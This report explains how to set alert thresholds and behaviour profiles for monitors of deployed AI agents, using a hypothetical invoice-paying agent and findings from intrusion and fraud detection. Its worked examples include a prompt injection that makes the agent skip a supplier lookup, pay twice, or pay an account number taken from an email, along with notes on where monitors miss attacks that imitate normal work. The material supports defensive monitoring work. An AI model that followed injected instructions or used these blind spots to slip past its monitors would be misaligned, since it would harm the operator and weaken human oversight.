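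The simplest rule is the one AWS recommends for cost metrics, a limit of 2 or 3 standard deviations. In a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, about 95% of values lie within 2 standard deviations of the mean and 99.7% within 3, according to Beznosov's lecture slides, *Intrusion Detection* (2012). Beznosov lists data that do not follow this distribution as a weakness of the method.

If the invoice agent's tool calls per session were normally distributed, about 0.13% of harmless sessions would exceed the 3-standard-deviation limit of 12 calls, causing about 13 false alerts a day. But such counts are often lopsided. If they follow a log-normal distribution (meaning their logarithms are normally distributed) with the same mean and standard deviation, about 1.1% of harmless sessions exceed the limit, causing about 110 false alerts a day.

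A limit set 3 standard deviations above the mean works even worse for rare events. Suppose the invoice agent runs 10,000 sessions a day and hands 1% of them to a clerk. Each session has either 0 or 1 handovers, with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the limit is 0.31. Every session with a handover exceeds that limit, so the agent triggers 100 alerts a day for doing something it is supposed to do.

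An empirical quantile requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The operator sorts the scores of past harmless sessions and picks the value that only the chosen share of them exceeds. The invoice agent produces 140,000 sessions in two weeks, so a share of 0.09% puts the threshold at about the 126th-highest score. An agent with 20 sessions a day has only 280 scores after two weeks, and 0.09% of 280 is about a quarter of a session, so its data contain no suitable value for the threshold.

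A quantile also converts easily into time between alarms, which is more meaningful to staff than a percentage. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) makes this conversion for an attack detector with data sampled every 10 seconds and gets about one false alarm every three hours. For the invoice agent, 0.09% works out to one false alarm every 2 hours and 40 minutes.

Tied scores can make the chosen false-alarm rate unattainable. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a system that warns of failing agent runs, sorts sessions into a limited number of risk states. With a false-alarm budget of 10%, 25 of its 48 test runs raised no alerts. In those runs, so many successful sessions had reached the highest-risk state that alerting on it would have exceeded the budget. If a monitor raises no alerts, the operator should check for ties before concluding that the agent is behaving well.

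### Conformal p-values

A plain quantile ignores the fact that a small sample may represent the agent poorly. Conformal p-values adjust for the size of the sample. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the basic procedure:

1. Divide the known harmless sessions into two sets and build the scoring method from the first.
2. Score the n sessions in the second, called the calibration set.
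3. Score each new session and compute p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1).
4. Raise an alert if p is at or below the chosen false-positive rate.

If 4 of 500 calibration sessions score at least as high as a new session, the new session's p-value is (4 + 1)/(500 + 1), or about 1%. If the monitor raises an alert whenever the p-value is at or below a chosen threshold, the probability that a harmless session raises an alert is at most that threshold, whatever the scoring method. With a bad scoring method, this guarantee still holds, but the monitor catches few harmful sessions. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that a new harmless session is equally likely to have any rank among the scores.

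With 500 calibration sessions, p cannot go below 1/501, or about 0.2%. An operator who wants a threshold of 0.09% needs at least 1,110 sessions. The invoice agent produces that many in under three hours, but an agent with 20 sessions a day takes eight weeks.

The calibration sessions also have to be harmless. If 0.1% of sessions are harmful, a random sample of 1,110 has a 67% chance of containing at least one. If a harmful session has the highest score in the sample, the monitor will flag only sessions that score even higher. Staff should check the highest-scoring calibration sessions by hand, because they set the threshold.

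Another weakness, which Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, is that the guarantee holds only on average over many possible calibration sets, while an operator usually reuses a single one. With 1,110 calibration sessions and a target of 0.09%, there is about a 13% chance that the true false-positive rate is more than double the target. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter version that holds for most individual calibration sets but somewhat lowers recall.

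Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives a formula for the smallest sample that can support such a claim. To be confident at level 1 − δ that the false-positive rate is at most α, an operator needs at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) independent harmless cases. For a 5% rate at 95% confidence, that is 59 cases. For a 0.09% rate at the same confidence, it is about 3,330, which the invoice agent handles in 8 hours and the smaller agent in more than five months.

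### Thresholds from analyst hours and from costs

An operator can also set the threshold according to how much time its staff have to check alerts. If each alert takes 20 minutes and the team has 6 hours a day for checking, it can handle 18 alerts a day. A monitor with 0.9 recall and a 0.09% false-positive rate would produce 18, of which 9 are true and 9 false. At a 1% false-positive rate, it would produce 109 alerts a day, which would take about 36 hours to check.

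With a budget, staff can investigate the 18 highest-scoring sessions each day without knowing the prevalence, but they will investigate the same number on a quiet day as during a mass attack. Adding a fixed threshold would at least show when more sessions than usual score above it.

Operators can give riskier agents a larger share of the budget, but the scores still need a sound reference. *Recursive Governance* (2026) simulates such budgets for several tiers of agents.

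In one tier, a poorly calibrated reference raised the drift threshold from about 0.052 to 0.126, so an agent that had clearly drifted triggered only a mild warning.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Hennhöfer and colleagues include in their software, instead limits the expected share of alerts that are false. The operator sorts the day's m p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most k/m times the tolerated share of false alerts, and flags the k sessions with the lowest values. For 10,000 sessions and a tolerated share of 50%, the 18th-lowest p-value may be at most 0.0009. If nine harmful sessions have the lowest p-values, about nine harmless ones also fall below 0.0009, and the procedure flags roughly 18. The operator doesn't need to know the prevalence to arrive at the 0.09% rate.

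The procedure needs a large calibration set. With 500 calibration sessions, it would flag nothing unless at least 40 sessions shared the lowest possible p-value, and a typical day would have only about 29. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the p-values also depend on one another because they share a calibration set, but Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure's guarantee still holds on average.

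That guarantee concerns unusual sessions, which may be harmless. For example, the invoice agent's year-end run differs from the calibration set, so an alert on it is correct by the procedure's definition, but the analyst who opens the alert will consider it a false alarm.

Expected cost is the only one of these criteria that weighs a missed attack against a wasted investigation. Suppose that checking an alert costs $20 and missing a harmful session costs $5,000. Raising the threshold also lowers recall, so compare these two invented settings of the same detector:

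| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.09% |
| Recall | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Alerts a day | 109 | 15 |
| Cost of checking | $2,180 | $300 |
| Cost of misses | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $7,180 | $20,300 |

The lower threshold is far cheaper, even though 92% of its alerts are false. At these costs, an alert is worth opening whenever the chance of harm exceeds 20/5,000, or 0.4%. This seems to contradict Axelsson, but the calculation assumes that analysts check the hundredth alert as carefully as the first and in time to stop the payment, and he doubted that they would stay attentive. An operator who chooses the lower threshold should therefore plant test attacks among the alerts to check whether analysts still recognise them.

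When a system learns its alert threshold from rewards, the threshold depends on how those rewards are weighted, and designers can get the weights backwards. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose RiskGate, a system that tries several thresholds and learns which gets the best reward. It scores 1.5 for a correct alert, 0.5 for a correct silence, −1 for a miss and −2 for a false alarm. With those rewards, an alert has the higher expected score only when the session is more likely harmful than not. Marín and Chaudhary present the weights as cautious, since they would rather accept false positives than miss violations, but the weights penalise a false alarm more than a miss. They have not yet tested the system empirically.

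Operators also have options between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses one such option, "waiting-time policies". Waiting is better suited to an intruder who returns repeatedly than to an agent that can post a payment within seconds.

### Many metrics and many calls

Each additional metric makes a harmless session more likely to trigger an alert. Suppose a profile contains 20 independent, normally distributed metrics, each with limits at 3 standard deviations. A harmless session stays within all the limits with probability 0.9973²⁰, or about 95%. The other 5% of harmless sessions trigger an alert, which for the invoice agent means more than 500 sessions a day.

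The Bonferroni correction divides the tolerated rate by the number of metrics. To keep the total at 0.09%, each of the 20 metrics gets 0.0045%, which puts its limits at about 4.1 standard deviations if the data are normal. The correction works even if the metrics are related, but it is then stricter than necessary. Tool calls, tokens and cost tend to rise together, so 20 metrics may measure only a handful of separate things. Combining the metrics into one score and setting the threshold at a quantile of that score avoids the problem.

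Checking every tool call also makes false alarms more likely. Gao calculates that with a 5% false-positive rate per check, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% over 10 independent checks and 64% over 20. For the invoice agent, a 1% rate per call would flag about 6% of harmless sessions with 6 calls.

The remedy is to calibrate on whole sessions. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a robotics paper, takes the highest score in each successful calibration episode and ranks a new episode's highest score among them. This limits the chance of a false alarm per episode, however many steps it has. The invoice agent's operator could do the same with the agent's sessions and still stop a session at the first call whose score passes the threshold.

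### Detecting change over weeks

A compromised agent may just make slightly more payments than it used to, which shows only when the operator compares groups of sessions.

Marín and Chaudhary compare the mix of recent tool calls, p, with the baseline mix, q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log₂(p/q), summed over the tools. It is zero when the two mixes are identical. Suppose 40% of the invoice agent's calls normally read mail, 40% look up suppliers and 20% post payments. If the shares change to 30%, 30% and 40%, the divergence is 0.15 bits. To set the threshold, Marín and Chaudhary simulate 5,000 windows of 200 calls from the baseline and, with their default settings, use the divergence that 0.5% of the windows exceed. In this example the threshold is about 0.04 bits, so the 0.15-bit change raises an alarm. A shift to 38%, 38% and 24% gives 0.007 bits and would not raise one.

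At 60,000 calls a day, the invoice agent fills 300 windows of 200 calls each, so a false-alarm rate of 0.5% means one or two false alarms a day. If the agent calls a tool that never appears in the baseline, the formula gives an infinite result, so the operator has to give unseen tools a small starting share in the baseline.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations over time. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) places the monitoring of language models within the same theory of change detection, which it traces to a 1954 paper by Page. In a common version, the operator starts S at zero and updates it each day:

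S = max(0, previous S + z − 0.5)

Here z is the day's distance above the reference mean in standard deviations, and an alert is raised when S reaches a limit such as 5. Subtracting 0.5 each day pulls S back towards zero when behaviour is normal. The invoice agent hands over about 100 sessions a day, with a standard deviation of about 10. If handovers rise to 110 a day and stay there, S grows by 0.5 a day on average and reaches 5 in about 10 days. A daily limit of 3 standard deviations would take 44 days on average to detect the same rise.

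The choice of reference matters as much as the choice of test. Suppose handovers grow by 2% a week and the operator compares each Monday with the Monday before. Every comparison shows a rise of 2%, or 0.2 standard deviations, so the alarm never sounds. Compared with a fixed reference, the count passes 3 standard deviations in week 14, when it is 32% above where it started. A CUSUM using the same reference would sound the alarm in week 9. Even with a rolling 90-day average, like the longer of Sharif's two windows, the count stays only about 15%, or 1.5 standard deviations, above the reference. With a fixed reference, either an attack or business growth can set off the alarm, so someone has to investigate and decide whether to replace the reference.

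### Tests that allow continual checking

An ordinary statistical test limits the chance of a false alarm on a single check, so an operator who repeats it every hour will eventually get one by chance. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this on a language model that grades other systems' output. A rolling test based on standard deviations, which the paper calls the industry default, raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A calibrated Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, kept to its chosen false-alarm rate but missed a subtle change. An anytime-valid test raised false alarms on 3% of unchanged streams and detected most of the changes.

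Anytime-valid tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator checks the results. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains them as a betting game. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and repeatedly bets that the agent has changed, at odds that give no expected profit if it has not. The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 1/α. If the agent has not changed, the probability that the wealth ever gets that high is at most α, by Ville's inequality. Setting the alarm at a wealth of 100 therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole run to at most 1%.

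To test the claim that the invoice agent hands over at most 1% of its sessions, a fair bet could double the gambler's wealth after each handover and multiply it by 0.98/0.99 after every other session. If the true rate rises to 3%, the wealth typically reaches 100 after about 420 sessions, or one hour. If the rate rises only to 1.1%, the wealth shrinks and the alarm will probably never sound. A smaller bet, which multiplies the wealth by 1.1 after a handover, would detect the rise to 1.1% in about nine days. Since nobody knows the size of a change in advance, practical methods spread the starting wealth over many bets.

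Learned profiles need a margin for error, because a rate estimated from past sessions is never exactly right and the test will eventually detect the estimation error. Kurečka and colleagues therefore test against a range of plausible models. For the invoice agent, the operator might bet against "at most 1.1%" even if the measured rate was 1%.

This protection delays the alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reports an experiment on a question-answering model in which the error risk passed its limit at step 280, and the two methods tested raised the alarm at about steps 500 and 530. These tests are also poor at catching single sessions. In one standard version that Hennhöfer and colleagues describe, the most extreme session possible with 500 calibration sessions multiplies the wealth by about 11, well short of 100, so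 an operator needs a separate threshold for individual sessions.

### Assumptions that agents break

| Method | What it assumes | How agents break it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | Normally distributed metrics | Counts are skewed, and rare actions are zero in most sessions |
| Quantiles | Future harmless sessions resemble past ones | Workloads, models and tools change |
| Conformal p-values | Exchangeable sessions | Stored memories and shared suppliers link sessions |
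| Alert budget | Harmful sessions rank near the top | An attacker can imitate ordinary work |
| Expected cost | Known prevalence, recall and losses | Operators have few confirmed attacks to estimate them from |
| Divergence with simulated windows | Independent calls from a fixed mix | Each call depends on earlier ones |
| CUSUM | A known reference and independent observations | The reference is an estimate, and busy days come together |
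| Anytime-valid tests | A correct range for normal behaviour | Legitimate growth can leave the range |

When these assumptions fail, false alarms can exceed the intended rate. Gao calibrated monitors on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for testing prompt injection. The monitors use a model's internal activity instead of its tool calls, but the thresholds work the same way. Thresholds set to allow false alarms in at most 10% of cases produced them in 18.7% to 20%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, Gao estimates that the chance of a result as bad as 18.7% would have been about 0.2%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

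*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) set thresholds on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tools and tested them on the fourth. A single fixed threshold stayed within a 2% risk limit in only 14 of 24 combinations of model and tool group. Separate conformal thresholds for each field of a tool call stayed within the limit in all 24, which suggests that finer calibration can still work when the tools change.

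Hennhöfer and colleagues describe another partial remedy, which gives more weight to the calibration sessions that most resemble current work. This could help the invoice agent if large suppliers started to send a bigger share of the invoices, but it cannot help with sessions of a kind missing from the calibration set, such as the first use of a new payment tool.

None of these false-alarm guarantees applies to recall. One of Gao's monitors had an AUROC of 0.92, meaning that it scored a random harmful run above a random harmless one 92% of the time. At the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe run.

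## What intrusion detection has learned about profiling programs and users

Intrusion detection researchers have built behaviour profiles since the 1980s, first of people and later of programs. Their experiments show how well such profiles work at the low false-alarm rates an operator can tolerate, and why some behaviour is easier to profile.

### Denning's model and its successors

Many intrusion detectors follow the design in Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). In her model, subjects (mostly users) act on objects, such as files, programs and printers. Each log record contains the subject, the action and the object. A profile is a statistical description of how a subject normally acts on an object, for example how often a user logs in per hour or how much processor time a program takes. The software matches each new record to a profile, reports large deviations and updates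 the profile. For the invoice agent, a profile would describe how many payments the agent (the subject) normally makes through the payment service (the object) per session.

SRI International, a research institute in California, built detectors along these lines. Anderson, Lunt and colleagues (1995), in *Detecting Unusual Program Behavior Using the Statistical Component*, describe how one of them, NIDES, scores a user:

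1. For each measure, such as files opened or processor time, NIDES keeps a long-term distribution. Old records lose weight with a typical half-life of 30 days, so a record from 60 days ago counts a quarter as much as one from today.
2. It calculates a number, Q, for how far the user's recent behaviour departs from the long-term distribution.
3. It checks how often this user's Q has been that high before.
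4. It puts the results for all measures on a common scale and combines them into one score. The score has a yellow and a red alert level, usually set to keep false alarms to 1% and 0.1%.

The third step allows for people concentrating on one task at a time, so that a user's normal activity in one afternoon differs somewhat from their normal activity over a month. It also gives erratic users more latitude than steady ones.

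Anderson and colleagues then used NIDES to profile programs instead of people, aiming to detect someone running an unapproved program under the name of an approved one. The logs covered 288 programs, but only 30 had enough records for a profile, and 26 went through the full set of tests. The researchers took five records from two resource-intensive programs and disguised them as each of the 26 in turn. NIDES caught 101 of the 130 disguised records, or 78%. The researchers acknowledge that five records are too few to generalise from, so they also disguised each of the 26 programs as each of the others. For 16 of the 26 profiles, NIDES flagged at least half the impostors' records at the red level, but most programs could still pass as at least one other.

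Two of their findings apply directly to agents. Some programs' behaviour shifted from month to month, so the researchers wanted training data from a longer period. They also found that giving a group of programs a shared profile made impostors harder to catch, even when the programs had similar functions. This gives some empirical support to AWS's advice to keep a separate baseline for each agent. Peer groups could still serve as a second comparison, which is how Sharif uses them.

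### Profiling a program by its short sequences of calls

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) tried a much simpler description of normal behaviour in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*. They used only the order of a program's system calls and ignored everything else, including processor time and memory. A system call is a request from a program to the operating system, for example to open a file. A program can do little damage except through system calls, much as an agent's model can act only through tool calls.

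Their method records which call follows which, at every distance up to a chosen limit k. Suppose k is 3 and a normal run consists of these eight calls:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

The database notes that read and getrlimit can come one place after open, that mmap can come two places after it, and that mmap and close can come three places after it. It holds similar entries for the other calls. Now suppose that a new run has open in place of the fourth call. Four of its pairs are missing from the database:

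- open three places after open
- open two places after read
- open directly after open
- getrlimit two places after open

A run of L calls contains k × (L − (k + 1)/2) pairs. Here k = 3 and L = 8, which gives 3 × (8 − 2) = 18 pairs, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

Forrest and colleagues tested the method mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They wrote 112 messages to cover as many normal variations as possible, including long messages, forwarded mail and mail that bounced. These produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 different pairs at a window of six calls (k = 5). Almost all the pairs appeared within the first 3,000 calls. The researchers then compared other activity with this database:

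| Activity | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|
| Other ordinary programs | 4.8% to 32.1% |
| Attack using a special command option | 4.1% |
| Attack through the system log, four runs | 1.5% to 4.2% |
| Attack through an old mail alias | 0.3% |
| Two failed attacks | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Mail-forwarding loop, a harmless mistake | 1.8% |

Even this crude measure picked up some trace of every attack. But the forwarding loop scored higher than one of the successful attacks through the system log, so any threshold low enough to catch every attack would also flag the loop, which was only a mistake. The experiment also gives no false-positive rate, because the researchers kept adding normal messages to the database until none produced a mismatch, and they had not yet tried the method on a mail server in regular use. In a follow-up, *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and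 Somayaji (1998) also recorded programs while people were using them.

Forrest and colleagues expected the method to work for many programs because a program's code rarely changes and makes its system calls at fixed places. They also assumed that an attack would cause the program to make sequences of calls it doesn't normally make. They expected to miss attacks that don't cause unusual sequences, as well as intruders who log in to someone else's account.

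### The same method on the invoice agent

Suppose the invoice agent has three tools, and one normal session handles two invoices:

read mail, look up supplier, pay, read mail, look up supplier, pay

With k set to 2, this session puts six pairs in the database. In a later session, a prompt injection makes the agent skip the second lookup and pay twice:

read mail, look up supplier, pay, read mail, pay, pay

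Three pairs are new: a payment directly after reading mail, a payment directly after another payment, and a payment two places after another payment. The session has 2 × (6 − 1.5) = 9 pairs, so its mismatch rate is 3/9, or 33%.

A harmless session can score higher than the hijacked one. When a supplier sends an invoice followed by a reminder, the agent reads both emails, looks up the supplier and pays. Two of this session's five pairs are new, which gives a mismatch rate of 40%.

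More training data solves this problem but can make hijacked sessions harder to detect. Once the database includes the session with the reminder, similar sessions score zero. But it will also come to include sessions in which the agent pays one invoice in two instalments, so a payment directly after another payment will count as normal. The hijacked session's score then falls to 22%. With three tools and k = 2, only 18 pairs are possible, and these three normal sessions already contain 10 of them. If all 18 occur in ordinary work, the method can never flag anything. Sendmail did not have this problem because Unix had about 180 system calls, which at k = 5 makes 162,000 possible pairs, and the database held less than 1% of them.

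The mismatch rate also depends on session length. The three original mismatches would give a rate of only 2.6% in a session of 60 calls, so an operator should look at the number of mismatches as well as the percentage.

Forrest and colleagues ignored the arguments of each call, which is the most serious gap in their method. A session that reads an email, looks up the supplier and then pays an account number from the email has no mismatches, even though the account number matters more than the order of the calls for an agent that moves money.

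### Profiling people

Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, ran a well-known test of whether profiles of users can detect masqueraders, people who use someone else's account. They recorded the first 15,000 Unix commands from each of about 70 users, keeping only the command names for privacy. They chose 50 users as targets and used the other 20 as masqueraders.

Each target's first 5,000 commands served as training data. The researchers divided the rest into blocks of 100 commands and inserted blocks from the masqueraders. After each clean block, a masquerade had a 1% chance of starting, and once started, it had an 80% chance of continuing into the next block. The resulting 40 masquerades made up 4.74% of the test data, and 21 of the 50 targets had none. The people who ran the detectors did not know where the masquerades were.

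| Method | What it measures | False alarms | Masquerade blocks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Use of commands that few people use | 1.4% | 60.6% |
| Bayes one-step Markov | How likely each command is after the previous one | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Hybrid multistep Markov | How likely each command is after the previous ten | 3.2% | 50.7% |
| Compression | How well new commands compress together with old ones | 5.0% | 65.8% |
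| Sequence-Match | Similarity of the last ten commands to past sequences | 3.7% | 63.2% |
| IPAM | How often the next command is among four predictions | 2.7% | 58.9% |

The researchers set a target false-alarm rate of 1% for the first four methods, and none met it. When they adjusted the thresholds afterwards to produce exactly 1%, even the best methods missed about 70% of the masquerade blocks. The detectors caught more with more time, but after ten blocks, or 1,000 commands, they had still caught only 40% to 50% of the masquerades. If the uniqueness method performed the same on the invoice agent's sessions, it would raise about 140 false alerts a day, and fewer than 3% of its alerts would be true.

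Updating the profiles helped some methods and hurt others. To keep masqueraders out of the training data, the compression method added new data only if that data had raised no alarm. This excluded the user's own unusual work, so the profile became narrower and the threshold fell, until the method began to flag normal variation as an attack. An operator who refreshes an agent's baseline only from sessions without alerts could have the same problem. The operator could counter it by having staff check some flagged sessions and add the harmless ones to the baseline.

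Maxion and Townsend (2002), in *Masquerade Detection Using Truncated Command Lines*, did better on the same data with naive Bayes, a method common in sorting text. It ignores the order of commands and gives each one a probability:

(times the user typed it + 0.01) / (all the user's commands + 0.01 × number of distinct commands)

The detector multiplies the probabilities for a block and compares the result with the same calculation for everybody else. It caught about 61% of masquerade blocks, 56% more than the uniqueness method, with a false-alarm rate of 1.3%.

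Maxion and Townsend also criticised the original experiment for testing different targets against different masqueraders. When a detector missed a block, nobody could tell whether the cause was the target, the masquerader or the method. For four of the methods, between 14% and 21% of the hits came from repeatedly recognising the same masquerader. They therefore ran a second experiment that tested every user's profile against all 49 other users. Anyone who tests monitors on several agents should likewise plant the same simulated attacks in every agent's logs.

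The masqueraders were also ordinary people doing their own work. Schonlau and colleagues considered this a worst case, because a real intruder would probably behave more strangely. *Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search Behavior Modeling Approach* argues that much of this research tested whether a detector could identify who typed a set of commands, which is different from detecting an attack. Its detector models how people search a computer, and it caught every masquerader in a new dataset with 1.4% false positives. The results aren't directly comparable because the datasets differ, but it still makes sense to profile the actions an intruder needs to take instead of everything the user does. For the invoice agent, those would include paying a new account and changing a supplier's bank details.

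### Whether an agent resembles a program or a person

Like a program, an agent has a narrow set of tools and works in separate sessions, but it chooses its steps more like a person. Sendmail's code determined the sequence of its system calls, whereas no code determines which tool the invoice agent calls next.

This weakens both kinds of profile. The sequence method relies on fixed code to keep normal behaviour regular. The uniqueness method relies on people having distinctive vocabularies, as the Unix users did. Almost half the commands in the training data came from only one user each. Nine invoice agents with the same three tools have the same vocabulary, so under naive Bayes a session would fit all nine about equally well. A fourth tool would change the score sharply, but a list of permitted tools can catch that without statistics.

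An operator can measure how program-like an agent is by repeating a check from Forrest and colleagues, who plotted the number of different pairs in the database against the number of calls recorded. A sequence profile is worth having if the curve flattens early while most possible pairs are still absent, because this shows that the agent's behaviour is regular. The profile is useless if the curve flattens because nearly every pair has appeared. The invoice agent makes 3,000 calls in a little over an hour, so the operator would get the first results quickly, though month-end work might add pairs later.

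Developers can also make an agent more like a program. If the software around the invoice agent always runs the supplier lookup before it allows a payment, a payment without a lookup means either something has broken or someone has bypassed the software.

Agents also leave better records than either experiment used, because the operator can log each call's arguments. Schonlau and colleagues had no arguments in their data, and Forrest and colleagues chose not to use them. The poor detection rates for people are therefore a reason to be cautious about profiles that use only the names of actions, but a monitor with fuller records may well do better.

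### Writing down what a program may do

Specification-based detection replaces the learned profile with a written one. Calvin Ko, George Fink and Karl Levitt developed this approach in the 1990s for programs that run with full administrative rights. As Forrest and colleagues describe it, a specification written in a formal language lists the system calls each program may make and their allowed parameters. A monitor reports anything outside the specification. Forrest and colleagues preferred to learn from examples because that avoids having to work out a specification from the program's code.

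The declared profiles and policy languages for agents are the modern version of this idea. A short specification for the invoice agent might have three rules:

- The agent looks up the supplier before each payment.
- The payment goes to an account number that the lookup returned.
- The amount does not exceed the invoice total.

These rules handle the earlier examples better than the sequence method did. They allow the session with the reminder, and they allow the one with two instalments if the agent looks up the supplier before each instalment. They stop the double payment and also the payment to an account number from an email, where the sequence method found no mismatches. They would not stop a payment to a fraudulent account that someone had already entered in the supplier database.

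A specification for sendmail could draw on its code and documentation, but no code determines an agent's steps, so its specification has to come from the task. Paying invoices has firm rules that an accountant could quickly write down. A research assistant that reads whatever seems relevant has very few such rules, so its operator will have to rely more on learned profiles or on limits to what the assistant can access.

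### Why learned detectors were rarely deployed

By 2010, researchers had published a great deal on using machine learning to detect network attacks, but few organisations used it. *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) attributes this to finding attacks being fundamentally different from the tasks at which machine learning had done well. It groups the difficulties under five headings: outlier detection, the serious consequences of errors, the semantic gap, the diversity of network traffic, and evaluation. Some of these difficulties are less severe for agents.

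Outlier detection is difficult because machine learning is best at recognising things like those it has already seen, and a new attack may be unlike any of them. Lecture slides from Stanford, which draw on Sommer and Paxson's paper, recommend classification instead, training on examples of both harmless and harmful activity. These examples are easier to collect for agents than for networks, because an operator can attack a test copy of the invoice agent and record the results. But a classifier trained on known attacks may miss new kinds, as misuse detectors do.

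Errors do more harm in security than in film recommendations, but an operator can reduce the harm from false alarms by choosing a milder response. Somayaji (2002), in *Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis*, built an extension to Linux that slows down a program when its sequences of system calls look unusual. The invoice agent's operator could similarly hold a suspicious payment for an hour. Most invoices aren't due that soon, so a mistaken delay would do little harm, but the delay can stop a fraud only if someone reviews the payment within the hour.

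The semantic gap is the difference between knowing that an activity is unusual and knowing that it is harmful. When a detector flags an odd pattern of network packets, an analyst still has to work out what it means for the business. A tool call is easier to interpret, since "pay $5,000 to a new account" already describes a business event. Some of the gap remains, because the trace may not show whether a supplier really asked for new bank details.

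Network traffic varies enormously because thousands of programs and people produce it at once. An agent with one job has its biggest advantage here, because its profile covers a single kind of work. General-purpose assistants don't have this advantage. The Stanford slides recommend a narrow scope for any detector, so even one agent could have separate profiles for payments and for changes to supplier records.

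Evaluation is difficult because data on real attacks is scarce. Schonlau and colleagues noted that operators are reluctant to release data that would amount to admitting a break-in, and operators of agents have the same reason to withhold it. However, an operator can run an agent on the same invoice twenty times with a planted instruction and twenty times without, and compare the traces. Researchers could not repeat a Unix user's work under identical conditions in this way. Such tests show how a monitor responds to the attacks its operator thought of, but not how often real attacks occur. An intruder may also imitate normal behaviour, in agents as in networks.

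Sommer and Paxson's observation about deployment is probably out of date, since most respondents to Abnormal AI's 2026 survey said their organisations kept baselines for user sign-ins. Their explanation has held up better. Years later, Erbacher still found confusion about false-alarm rates, and participants in the NIST workshops were unsure what to do once a monitor had found an anomaly. For agents, the difficulties of cost and evaluation remain largely unsolved, but variety has become easier to handle, at least when the agent has a narrow job.

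The Stanford slides also suggest using machine learning to find which features matter, then building an ordinary detector from them. If a learned profile of the invoice agent shows that payments almost always follow a supplier lookup, and that the exceptions are mostly errors or attacks, the operator can turn that pattern into a fixed rule. Analysts can see why such a rule fired, and it will not change when the baseline is updated.

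## What fraud monitoring has learned about profiling accounts

Banks and telephone companies profile their customers' accounts to detect thieves, and they have thousands of confirmed cases to test against, which intrusion researchers mostly lacked. Their problem is also closer to detecting a hijacked agent, because a thief who copies a card or phone adds transactions to an account that its owner is still using. A hijacked invoice agent could likewise keep paying genuine invoices between the fraudulent ones.

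### Scoring an event against its own account

Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, write that most fraud detection systems aim to produce a suspicion score. The score can draw on the customer's own history, general customer behaviour and patterns from earlier frauds. For example, some customers use one card only for petrol and another only for groceries, so a supermarket purchase on the petrol card is suspicious even though it would be normal on most other cards. General patterns help when an account is new. First-time cardholders usually start cautiously, while people moving a loan from another card often don't, so a bank can set different initial expectations for each group.

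For the invoice agent, the closest equivalent of a customer's account is a supplier. Suppose invoices from all suppliers average $2,000 with a standard deviation of $4,000. A $5,000 invoice is less than one standard deviation above the mean. But if it comes from a supplier whose invoices average $2,000 with a standard deviation of $300, it is 10 standard deviations above that supplier's mean. A profile of the supplier would catch this invoice even though a profile of the agent as a whole would miss it.

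### Learning which behaviour to profile

A monitor could track many features of an account. In *Adaptive Fraud Detection*, Fawcett and Provost (1997) used past frauds to choose which ones to track. They worked for the American telephone company NYNEX on cloned mobile phones. Phones of that time broadcast two identification numbers unencrypted, so a thief could pick them up, program them into another phone and make calls at the customer's expense.

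Their system has three stages:

1. **Learn the indicators.** A program compares fraudulent and legitimate calls within each account and writes rules that separate them. One example is that a call made at night from the Bronx has an 89% chance of being fraudulent on that account. From 879 accounts with over 500,000 calls, the program found 3,630 rules that applied to at least two accounts. It kept 99 that together covered the accounts.
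2. **Profile each account on the indicators.** Each rule becomes two monitors, which observe the account for 30 days known to be free of fraud. One monitor stores the highest number of matching calls in a day and reports any later day that exceeds it. The other stores the mean and standard deviation of the matching airtime. If a customer normally spends 5 minutes a night calling from the Bronx, with a standard deviation of 2, a night with 15 minutes scores (15 − 5)/2 = 5. A night with 3 minutes scores 0.
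3. **Combine the signals.** The system selects 11 of the 198 monitors, learns a weight for each and raises an alarm when the weighted sum for a day passes a threshold.

The first stage analyses each account separately because pooling accounts can hide signs of fraud. Suppose half the customers live in New York and half in Los Angeles, and thieves use each cloned phone in the city where its owner doesn't live. Where a call comes from is then an excellent clue within any one account, but it doesn't help detect fraud in the pooled data.

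Fawcett and Provost tested the system on 5,000 account-days (one account on one day), 20% of which contained fraud. They assumed that a false alarm cost $5 of an analyst's time and that missed fraud cost $0.40 per minute of airtime. Each detector used the threshold that had the lowest cost on the training data.

| Detector | Account-days classified correctly | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every account every day | 20% | $20,000 |
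| No alarms | 80% | $18,111 |
| Overlapping calls and impossible travel | 82% | $17,578 |
| Best single monitor | 85% | $7,940 |
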